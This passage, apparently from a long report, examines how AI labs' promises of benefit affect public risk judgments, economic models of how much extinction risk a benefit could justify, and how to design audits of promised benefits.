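When Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to Starr's data, they got very different results. For activities that people choose, the accepted risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would multiply the risk by about 3.5. For risks that people can't easily avoid, it rose with about the sixth power, so doubling the benefit would multiply the risk by about 64. The curve for unavoidable risks was based on only three points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electric power.

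Starr compared miners' accident rates with their total wages, but even a miner who faced no danger would earn something. After Otway and Cohen subtracted a basic wage of $2 an hour, the risk rose roughly in line with the extra pay. Starr's estimates of benefit also depended heavily on the method he chose. He valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American, while another reasonable method gave about $100.

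Otway and Cohen had no doubt that perceived benefits and perceived costs were related, but they thought it unlikely that a simple formula could describe the relationship. They also pointed out that accident records reflect the actual risks, not what people believed about them at the time. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues instead asked people for their opinions of a range of technologies.

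### How people link risk and benefit

More beneficial technologies tend to be riskier, because governments usually ban those that are dangerous and useless. People tend to perceive the opposite relationship, rating vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as high in benefit and low in risk, and cigarettes, alcohol and food additives as low in benefit and high in risk. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship*, found that this pattern was robust and linked to a person's overall opinion of the technology.

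In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that the earlier ratings reflect an affect heuristic, in which people judge risks and benefits from one overall feeling, so that higher perceived benefit lowers perceived risk. Someone who likes mobile phones, for example, will rate them as both useful and safe. But the ratings also fitted a less emotional explanation, in which people carefully weigh the risk against the benefit and give their net opinion in answer to both questions.

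To test the role of feeling, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 psychology students in Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and bicycles. About half the students had roughly five seconds for each rating, and the rest could take as long as they liked. If people rely on a quick feeling when they have little time to think, the link between risk and benefit ratings should be stronger among the hurried students.

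Students' ratings of risk and benefit were more strongly opposed under time pressure, but the difference was modest. The researchers calculated the correlation between each student's risk and benefit ratings, which runs from −1 (perfectly opposed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1. Without the two most extreme items, cigarettes and solar power, it averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The effect was clearer when the researchers compared different students' ratings of the same item. Under time pressure, students who thought an item more beneficial also thought it significantly less risky for 13 of the 23 items, compared with only two without time pressure.

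### Information about benefits alone

The second experiment by Finucane and colleagues more closely resembles a lab announcing a benefit. At the University of Oregon, 213 students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each group's texts covered only high benefits, low benefits, high risks or low risks. The high-benefit text on nuclear power described an almost unlimited supply of electricity that didn't depend on imported oil, and it contained nothing about safety.

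After reading about high benefits, students on average rated all three technologies as less risky. Information about risk also changed ratings of benefits. A text about nuclear power's good safety record lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale and raised its benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02.

Individual students were much less predictable than the averages. The texts had their intended direct effect in only half of cases. In those cases, the other rating moved as the theory predicted 45 percent of the time, stayed the same 31 percent and moved the opposite way 23 percent.

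*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table gives the average change in the rating that each text did not address.

| What the text described | Rating it did not address | Change on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| High benefits | Risk | −0.62 |
| Low benefits | Risk | −0.14 |
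| High risks | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Low risks | Benefit | +0.74 |

Three of the four results match the theory. The exception is that the text about low benefits did not make readers judge the risk to be higher. If AI follows the same pattern, an inflated benefit claim could lower people's estimate of the risk, and a disappointing evaluation years later might not raise it again. This is a guess, because nobody in the experiment read a claim and then a correction. The text about high risks caused the largest change, so people who warn about a technology can distort judgements of its benefits at least as much as its promoters can distort judgements of its risks.

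The replication is strong evidence that information about benefits changes judged risk, but it doesn't establish that feelings are the reason. Efendic and colleagues suggest that some people may read "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". They did not repeat the time-pressure experiment, and they cite work by Raue and colleagues (2019) that failed to find the negative relationship. Participants gave their second ratings straight after reading, so the change may fade. They also only rated risks and did not have to make a real decision, such as whether to live near a nuclear plant.

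### Surveys about AI

Surveys find the same negative link for AI. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI to rate possible developments over the next ten years. Each rated 15 of 71 statements, such as "AI creates many jobs", for personal risk, usefulness and overall value.

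Among the public, people who expected more benefit from AI tended to see less risk in it (a correlation of −0.64). The correlation was weaker among the academics (−0.30). Perhaps people who know more about AI find it easier to judge risks and benefits separately. But the team recruited the academics partly through its own contacts, and fewer than half of them described themselves as experts or leading authorities.

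Perceived benefit also influenced people's overall opinion more than perceived risk did, with about twice the weight among the public and three times the weight among the academics. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), which covers only the German public, the two ratings together explained 96 percent of the differences in value between the 71 statements. Changing what people expect to gain from an AI application would therefore be a good way to change their opinion of it.

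*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that 67.9 percent of respondents who strongly agreed that AI will make life easier saw it mainly as an opportunity, while 14.6 percent saw it mainly as a risk. But optimism did not necessarily come with opposition to rules. Even among respondents who thought current regulation too strict, 72.9 percent supported legal requirements for AI, compared with 93.4 percent of those who thought it not strict enough.

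These are all correlations. Hearing about benefits may make people less afraid of AI, or fear of AI may make people dismiss its benefits. Something else, such as trust in technology companies, may also affect both opinions.

### Experiments about AI

An experiment can separate these possibilities by randomly varying what people read. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports an experiment on AI regulation with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals differed at random in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

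Putting safety first made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and not statistically significant in China. It was stronger among people who saw AI as risky, and weaker among those with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs.

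Before choosing, everyone read a balanced description of the benefits and risks in that area. For the workplace, these included higher productivity and lost jobs. So people preferred safety even right after reading about the benefits. But because everyone read about both, the experiment can't show whether a longer or more impressive list of benefits would have changed their minds.

No published experiment appears to have tested real benefit claims from AI labs in this way. Researchers could easily run one. They could show one group DeepMind's 2019 announcement about its kidney app, a second group the same announcement plus the result it left out, that patients' recovery had not improved, and a third group nothing. They could then ask each group how likely AI is to cause serious harm, how much risk they would accept, and how strictly governments should regulate AI. To test whether a correction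 works, they could show a fourth group the announcement first and the omitted result a week later.

### Benefits in arguments about pace and regulation

Labs and governments already argue as if benefits should affect how much risk society accepts. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "because the upside of AGI is so great", the company did not think it possible or desirable to stop its development forever. He also accepted that the leading projects might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models. A month earlier, Hassabis told TIME, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things."

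OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation". That month Amodei wrote for Anthropic that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, warning against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good".

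The US vice-president, JD Vance, put the argument more bluntly at a summit in Paris in February 2025: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety."

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and two other lab leaders, Altman and Hassabis, backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He still opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation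 that serves the companies it is supposed to control.

Amodei also wrote *Machines of Loving Grace*, which forecasts a century of medical progress in a decade, so believing in very large benefits doesn't commit anyone to maximum speed. A delay postpones the benefits, and some people may die waiting for them, but a serious accident could permanently deprive everyone of them. People who agree about the size of the benefits can therefore disagree about pace if they disagree about how likely an accident is, or whether a delay would make one less likely.

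### Polls and local votes

Promises of benefit have not made most Americans want faster progress. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found this in all of them. In one, a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

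The polls do not prove that the promises had no effect, since opinion might have been even more negative without them. Some people may believe in the benefits and still want developers to slow down, while others do not seem to believe in them. The benefit labs promise most often is better health. In the German survey, the public thought AI was much less likely to improve people's health than the academics did, and more likely to destroy humanity.

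On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* cites CNBC's count of 41 measures across 10 states, proposing various limits on construction. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution.

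These votes were about the local effects of data centres, so they are weak evidence of what people think about AI's benefits in general. A new medicine would help patients everywhere, but the people near a data centre would live with its noise, water use and effect on their bills. They can vote against the data centre without doubting that the medicine will work. They may also object because they did not choose the risk. Starr estimated that people accept risks they choose about 1,000 times more readily than risks that others impose on them. Otway and Cohen considered that number speculative but agreed that control over a risk matters. Residents have little control over a data centre once a company has built it.

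### A legitimate reason or a distortion

Accepting a risk because of a benefit is reasonable. Patients do it when they agree to surgery, and a society that refused every risk would have no vaccines, cars or electricity. On this view, labs ought to describe the benefits they expect, because people can't decide sensibly about AI if they hear only about its dangers. People can also be right to judge a risk as lower after hearing about benefits. Someone who learns that hospitals have used a system successfully for years has learned something about its safety as well as its usefulness.

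The text about nuclear power's high benefits gave readers no evidence about its risks, yet people who read texts of that kind lowered their estimates of the risk. A promise of future medicines likewise contains no information about whether an advanced AI system will behave safely. The promise can give people a reason to accept a 1 percent chance of harm, but it misleads them if it makes them think that chance is only 0.5 percent, even if the medicines eventually arrive.

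The benefit should also come from the technology that carries the risk, a point Joshi makes in objecting to AI companies' climate claims. AlphaFold and Google's cooling controller are specialised systems, while the proposals to slow down mainly concern much more general ones. A lab can reply that general systems will produce bigger benefits of the same kind, but that is a new forecast and needs its own evidence.

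Misreported benefits may distort people's judgment more than the affect heuristic does. In the replication, reading about high benefits changed judged risk by only 0.62 points on a ten-point scale. Errors in reported benefits can be far larger, as when a news site overstated the savings from DeepMind's cooling system about ninefold. That error would have misled even a reader who judged the risks and benefits separately and weighed them carefully.

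## How much risk a promised benefit would justify

People who judge risks and benefits separately still have to decide how much risk a benefit is worth. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, modelled this for the most extreme case, in which AI could make everyone much richer or kill everyone. He published the model in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), after a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In the model, very fast growth can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction or almost none, depending on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer and on whether AI also lengthens their lives.

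### The calculation in one step

Economists use "utility" for a number that measures how good a life is. Set the utility of being dead at 0. Let U₀ be people's utility without the AI, U₁ their utility if the AI works as promised, and d the chance that it kills everyone. The gamble is worth taking if:

(1 − d) × U₁ > U₀

The largest acceptable risk, d*, is therefore:

d* = 1 − U₀ / U₁

Let c be consumption, measured so that today's American average is 1, and let U₀ be 6. The 6 comes from Jones, who values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year.

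U₁ depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption, c, rises. With logarithmic utility, 6 + ln c, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to utility. With the alternative, 7 − 1/c, every doubling adds half as much as the one before, and utility stays below 7.

Suppose AI promises a tenfold rise in consumption. Logarithmic utility rises to 6 + 2.30 = 8.30, which gives:

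d* = 1 − 6 / 8.30 ≈ 28 percent

On the other curve, utility rises only to 7 − 0.1 = 6.9:

d* = 1 − 6 / 6.9 ≈ 13 percent

If only a fifth of the gain arrives, measured in logarithms, log consumption rises by 0.46 (a fifth of 2.30), so consumption rises by a factor of 1.58. Utility is then 6.46 under the logarithmic function and 6.37 under the alternative.

| Rise in consumption | Acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | Acceptable risk, utility 7 − 1/c |
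|---|---|---|
| 1.58 times | 7 percent | 6 percent |
| 10 times | 28 percent | 13 percent |
| Unlimited | Anything short of certain extinction | 14 percent |

Delivering only a fifth of the promised growth cuts the acceptable risk by about three-quarters if utility is logarithmic, but by only a little more than half if utility is 7 − 1/c. Logarithmic utility rises by a fifth of the promised amount, while 7 − 1/c rises by about two-fifths, because the early gains are worth the most and the later ones add little. An exaggerated promise of wealth therefore overstates the acceptable risk by less if extra wealth soon adds little utility.

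In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) prefer curves that level off like the second one, because those curves match most estimates of how people treat risk. They find that, with such curves, a planner acting for everyone might refuse to develop the most powerful AI if the risk of extinction can't be removed.

### Jones's results

In Jones's first model, society can run the AI for as long as it likes. Every year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a fixed chance of extinction. Another year is worthwhile as long as:

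value of a year of life / yearly consumption < growth rate / yearly risk

With a yearly risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose. With logarithmic utility, it takes 40 years to reach 10. By then consumption has grown 55-fold, and humanity has had about a one-in-three chance of dying out. With utility of 7 − 1/c, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have faced a 4 percent risk of extinction.

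If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the right-hand side is only 5 and nobody should switch the AI on, whichever curve is right. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up". Since nobody knows the true risk to within a factor of two, the model can't be used to decide whether to proceed.

In his second model, people take the risk only once, when they adopt the AI. The model compares life with AI to an ordinary future in which consumption grows by 2 percent a year. The table gives the largest acceptable risk.

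| Utility | 10 percent growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic | 35 percent | 93 percent | 57 percent |
| 7 − 1/c | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29 percent |
| Levels off faster | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.5 percent |

On the middle curve, even unlimited consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1 percent, half the 14 percent in the one-step calculation. The figure is lower because it accounts for people becoming richer without AI, which reduces how much AI adds. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) made the same change to the first model, which in one case cut how long the AI was worth running from 37 years to 15.

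The last column shows how much longer lives matter. A tenth car adds little to a rich person's life, but an extra year of life is as good as the one before. In the one-step formula, an AI that doubled everyone's lifespan would double U₁ and justify a risk of 50 percent. (Jones's figures are lower because he gives less weight to the distant future.) If only a fifth of the extra years arrived, the limit would fall to:

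1 − 1 / 1.2 ≈ 17 percent

The doubled lifespan that Amodei forecasts would therefore justify far more risk than any promise of wealth on the curves that level off.

### Paying to reduce the risk

Neither of Jones's models includes the option of spending money to make AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) examines that option. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per person.

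In his main case, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, and research could remove at most half of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of national output on safety every year, which cuts the risk to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of output. In about a third of them, the best policy was to spend nothing, usually because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

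These figures include no value for future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

### Bostrom's argument about timing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to publicize the danger of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he nevertheless argues that people alive today should accept a high risk to get it. He compares developing it to having dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone now alive will eventually die without it.

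He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. The one-step formula, with years in place of utility, then gives:

1 − 40 / 1,400 ≈ 97 percent

If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 1 − 40 / 60, or 33 percent. The first figure therefore depends on a promise to abolish ageing, which no AI system has come close to delivering.

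The 97 percent figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching. Bostrom's later models add the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer. If that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of 9.4 years when the risk starts at 50 percent, 8 months when it starts at 20 percent, and none when it starts at 5 percent. If research makes no progress, waiting gains nothing, and the best choice in the model is to launch immediately even at a risk of 95 percent. But when Bostrom values each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the best choice at a 50 percent risk with no progress changes from launching immediately to never launching.

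The short delays also depend on how he models death. A constant death rate that leaves people 40 years on average is 2.5 percent a year. But Bostrom himself puts the number of deaths at 170,000 a day, which for eight billion people is:

170,000 × 365 / 8 billion ≈ 0.8 percent a year

Using that rate in his formula raises the best delay at a starting risk of 20 percent from 8 months to about 11 years. The right figure is in between, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

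Bostrom recommends developing the system quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety research to go fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can study it. He adds that a badly designed pause could push the work to less careful developers or become a permanent ban. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes another risk of pausing, that the systems a lab has already built may be dangerous while it waits.

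The argument soon reached people who run AI companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised it in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (2026).

### Who takes the risk and who gains

An extinction risk falls on everyone, but the same promised benefit is worth much more to some people than to others. Suppose utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to the American average, and everyone's consumption rises tenfold. Someone who consumes a quarter of the average goes from a utility of 3 to 6.6 and should accept an extinction risk of up to 55 percent. Someone who consumes four times the average goes from 6.75 to 6.975 and should accept only up to 3 percent. Bostrom similarly concludes that the old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and the healthy.

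This is a serious argument against letting comfortable people in rich countries decide to wait. But it assumes the poor would get their share of the gains, which even Amodei doesn't take for granted. If the gains went mainly to people who are already rich, the poor would bear the same risk for much less benefit.

The people who make the decision may not resemble either group. Growiec and Prettner expect it to fall to a few political leaders or heads of AI labs, whom they judge from public behaviour to be unusually willing to take risks. These leaders would also collect much of the profit and fame while imposing most of the risk on others. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors should accept an even higher risk.

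### Consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's argument on the grounds that a surgeon asks the patient before operating. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that many people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, though he has no survey to support this.

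In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) accepts that giving each person a veto, as medicine does, would have stopped most technological progress. He instead proposes elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it.

A vote wouldn't remove the conflict. If a majority chose to wait, some dying people who would have taken the gamble would lose their only chance. But nobody imposed their diseases on them, whereas a launch would impose a new danger on people who had refused it. Most legal and medical traditions require much stronger justification for imposing a danger on people than for failing to save them from an existing one.

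### Future generations and irreversible losses

Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases, but extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. Growiec and Prettner point out that people may reasonably take risks with their own lives that humanity shouldn't take with its existence, because when one person dies, their children and neighbours normally live on.

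Giving more weight to the future doesn't always favour caution in Jones's second model. If AI brings unlimited consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk on the curve 7 − 1/c falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, and it approaches zero as the weight on the future increases further. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 91 percent, mainly because fewer deaths make the population permanently larger and the model counts each additional life as a gain. Readers who don't think a larger population is better in itself have little reason to accept that number. Bostrom leaves future people out of his analysis, which is Häggström's other main complaint.

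Extinction is also permanent, while a decision to wait can be reversed. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who showed that when a powerful technology could do irreversible harm, it can be best to adopt it later. Waiting also does permanent harm to the people who die in the meantime, but the survivors can choose again with better information.

Repeated gambles make this more pressing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction in return for advanced AI. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a fresh 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be:

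0.98³⁵ ≈ 49 percent

### The cost of delay

About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI would have prevented all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in as many deaths, on average, as a 0.8 percent chance of extinction. The delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. For the 90-day wait that Amodei proposed, the threshold is about 0.2 points. This calculation counts only people alive today and treats every death equally.

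If AI would have prevented only a fifth of the deaths, a year's delay would have to lower the risk by just 0.16 points to be justified. An inflated promise therefore raises the risk that seems acceptable and makes waiting look more harmful than it is.

A pause in training more general AI systems would not have to hold back every benefit. Laboratories could keep using AlphaFold, and weather services could keep using their forecasting models. The pause would harm people whom only the stronger systems could have helped. There may be very many of them, but nobody can identify them in advance, so they have no group campaigning for them, whereas patients waiting for a delayed drug often do.

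### Past benefits as evidence about stronger systems

The measured benefits of AI so far have mostly been smaller or slower to arrive than promised. Putting that shortfall straight into the formula could mislead, because most of the systems involved were narrow tools. Some of the obstacles they faced, such as the length of clinical trials, would also slow a much stronger system, but others might not. Drug companies couldn't use AlphaFold to find out which proteins cause a disease, but a system that could plan and run its own research might be able to identify them.

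Past successes are also hard to extrapolate from. AlphaFold had a clearly defined problem, an agreed score and decades of public data, and research on ageing has nothing comparable.

An example shows how little a modest record should change the decision. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that advanced AI will bring the full tenfold rise in consumption or only a fifth of it. With logarithmic utility, that person should accept a risk of up to 19 percent. Then the early results turn out to be modest. Say there was a 90 percent chance of this if the later gains are small, and a 60 percent chance if they are large. The second number is high because, as Growiec and Prettner note, productivity can stagnate or even fall for a long time while companies reorganise around a new technology. The probability of the large gain becomes:

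0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 40 percent

The acceptable risk falls from 19 to 17 percent. A strong early record would raise it by a similarly small amount if it were equally weak evidence.

The record is even weaker evidence about the danger itself. A cooling controller or a weather model has no realistic way to cause human extinction, so years of safe use provide almost no evidence about the size of d for a system that could cause it.

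## How to design an audit of promised benefits

Researchers have often checked a lab's promise only after the lab announced success, using whatever data they could get. An audit planned when the lab makes the promise would produce much stronger evidence. It has seven steps: record the claim, define success, choose a comparison, secure the data, measure costs and harms as well as gains, publish the result, and repeat the audit later. Versions of these steps have been used in medicine and public works for decades, long enough for researchers to measure how well some of them work.

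### Recording the claim

A medical researcher who measures twenty outcomes can usually find one that improved. Since 2000, researchers have been able to name their main outcome in advance on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public US registry, to show that they didn't pick it after seeing the results.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the NHLBI, a US government research institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8 percent). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

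Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant improvement in some other heart-related measure, so they could have reported a success if their researchers had been free to pick the outcome afterwards. But Kaplan and Irvin don't conclude that registration caused the decline. Ordinary heart care was also improving, so new treatments had less to add.

A broader sample suggests a smaller effect. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* reports favourable results in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89 percent) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64 percent). Researchers who skip registration may be less careful in other ways, so even this gap may overstate the effect of registration.

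A register of AI labs' promises would record each lab's exact words and the date, and show any later revision beside the original. If it had included Hassabis's January 2025 remark about clinical trials, Isomorphic would have had a reason to correct the remark at once instead of sixteen months later. The UK government's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026) describes a similar rule for public programmes, under which officials should register their evaluation plans in advance, in as much detail as the programme justifies.

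### Defining success

Each register entry needs an outcome, a population, a baseline, a date and a threshold. The Royal Free's promise of "an immediate improvement" for kidney patients included no measure or threshold. The evaluators chose kidney recovery as the measure, and Streams failed on it. It would have passed if they had chosen unrecognised cases instead.

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) tells officials to establish a baseline by documenting exactly how the existing service works before they introduce AI. This is hardest when AI supports a judgement that nobody has measured, such as a nurse's view of which patient needs care most urgently.

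The threshold for success should be the size of the promised benefit. Suppose a lab promises that its tool will cut a death rate by 3 percentage points, and a study's 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 1 point. The tool may still help slightly, but the study is good evidence that the promise failed.

### Adjusting for optimism

Hospitals and ministries often have to decide before an audit can finish. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's manual for assessing spending proposals, requires officials to correct for "optimism bias" by raising their estimates of cost and time and lowering their estimates of benefit. They should base the size of the correction on the errors in their organisation's earlier forecasts.

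HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gives default corrections for organisations without such a record. For equipment and software, officials start by adding 200 percent to the estimated capital cost and 54 percent to the estimated time. The guidance has no default for benefits because the consultants who calculated the figures lacked the data. Officials instead work out how far the benefits could fall before the project stopped being worthwhile. If a tool costs £2 million and its promised benefits are worth £5 million, at least 40 percent of those benefits would have to be delivered to cover the cost.

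These corrections are a form of reference-class forecasting, which *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) applied to British transport. The forecaster takes a group of similar finished projects, measures how far each one's result differed from its forecast, and uses the spread of those errors to correct the new forecast.

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) tested whether this method works. Before the UK made it compulsory in 2003, large public projects cost an average of 38 percent more than estimated. The average overrun was 5 percent for 39 large transport projects approved afterwards, and 62 percent of them stayed within budget, above the official target of 50 percent. Among 68 American projects planned without the method, 53 percent stayed within budget, below the target of 70 percent.

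Part of this improvement is automatic, because a larger budget is harder to exceed. The study also left out cancelled projects. Individual projects still ranged from 58 percent under budget to 176 percent over, so although the method seems to correct the average error well, it can't predict how a particular project will turn out.

Park studied only costs. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) also collected data on benefits, as part of a dataset of 2,062 public projects in 104 countries. They divided the actual benefit, usually in the first year, by the forecast. This is the realisation ratio without adjustment for attribution. New railways carried 34 percent fewer passengers than forecast, and rapid bus lines fell short by 58 percent. The average shortfall across all types of project was only 6 percent.

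The correction therefore depends heavily on which past projects count as similar. A lab will argue that its new system is unlike the disappointing ones. HM Treasury answers the same argument by requiring clear evidence, preferably independently checked, before officials reduce the standard correction.

As a hypothetical AI example, suppose ten earlier hospital tools delivered between 0 and 110 percent of their promised benefit, with a median of 30 percent. A hospital promised 100 fewer deaths a year should then plan for about 30 fewer and prepare for the possibility of no reduction. Too few AI claims have both a promised and a measured figure to make such a list today, but each completed audit would add an entry.

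### Choosing a comparison

The comparison determines how much of a change evaluators can attribute to the system.

| Design | How it works | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Chance decides who gets the system | Its effect on outcomes | Needs many people if the outcome is rare |
| Staggered roll-out | Every site gets the system, but at different times | Its effect on outcomes, while eventually reaching everyone | Other changes may happen during the roll-out |
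| Difference-in-differences | Evaluators compare changes at sites with and without the system | Its effect, if both groups would otherwise have changed equally | Nobody can prove that they would have |
| On/off testing | One site alternates between the system and its usual method | Quick effects, such as energy savings | Misses effects that build up slowly or continue after the switch |
| Modelling | Analysts calculate the benefit from assumptions | What could happen, including distant or global effects | Measures nothing that has happened |

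Experiments are much easier to run on software than on a bridge because developers can control who has access and when. The UK government therefore advises evaluators to consider an experiment first.

An experiment is possible even when everyone already has the tool. Evaluators can randomly choose some staff for extra training in how to use it. Suppose the training raises the share of staff who use the tool from 30 to 70 percent, and their error rate ends up 2 percentage points below that of the other staff. The effect of using the tool is then:

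2 / (0.70 − 0.30) = 5 percentage points

This result applies to the staff who used the tool because of the training. It is valid only if the training didn't reduce errors in some other way.

Triage tools rank patients by how urgently they need care, which moves some up the queue and others down. If evaluators randomise patients within one waiting room, those assessed without the tool may wait longer because it moved others ahead of them, and the comparison will exaggerate the benefit. Randomising whole hospitals or whole weeks mostly avoids this.

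### The number of patients needed

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, but they are rare enough that small studies usually miss a real improvement. Let *p₁* be the death rate without the tool and *p₂* the rate with it. The number of patients needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, meaning that a useless tool would produce a significant difference in one study out of twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so the study will detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. For a fall in deaths from 10 to 9 percent:

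*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0819) / 0.01² ≈ 13,500

The study needs about 27,000 patients in total. At the Royal Free's rate of about 51 confirmed kidney cases a week, one hospital would take about ten years to reach that number. Larger effects can be detected with far fewer patients. Detecting a fall from 10 to 8 percent takes about 3,200 patients in each group, and detecting a fall from 10 to 5 percent takes about 430 in each.

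A study with 1,000 patients in each group would detect a fall from 10 to 9 percent only about 12 percent of the time. To be statistically significant, the measured fall would have to be at least 2.6 points, more than two and a half times the true effect. Small studies therefore often miss real benefits and exaggerate the few they detect, so a lab that publicises only its significant results will mislead people even if every study was honest.

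Randomising whole hospitals raises the number further, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar results. The formula above has to be multiplied by:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of patients per hospital, and *ρ* is the share of the variation in deaths due to differences between hospitals. With 500 patients per hospital and a *ρ* of 0.01, the multiplier is about 6, and each group needs about 81,000 patients. Turning the tool on and off within each hospital avoids most of this increase, because each hospital is then compared with itself.

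### Access to data

Evaluators need to arrange access to data before the system starts running. The British government keeps project records for only about six years, so Park couldn't recalculate the overruns from before 2003 and had to rely on an older Treasury study. Flyvbjerg and Bester found data on both costs and benefits for only 327 of their 2,062 projects.

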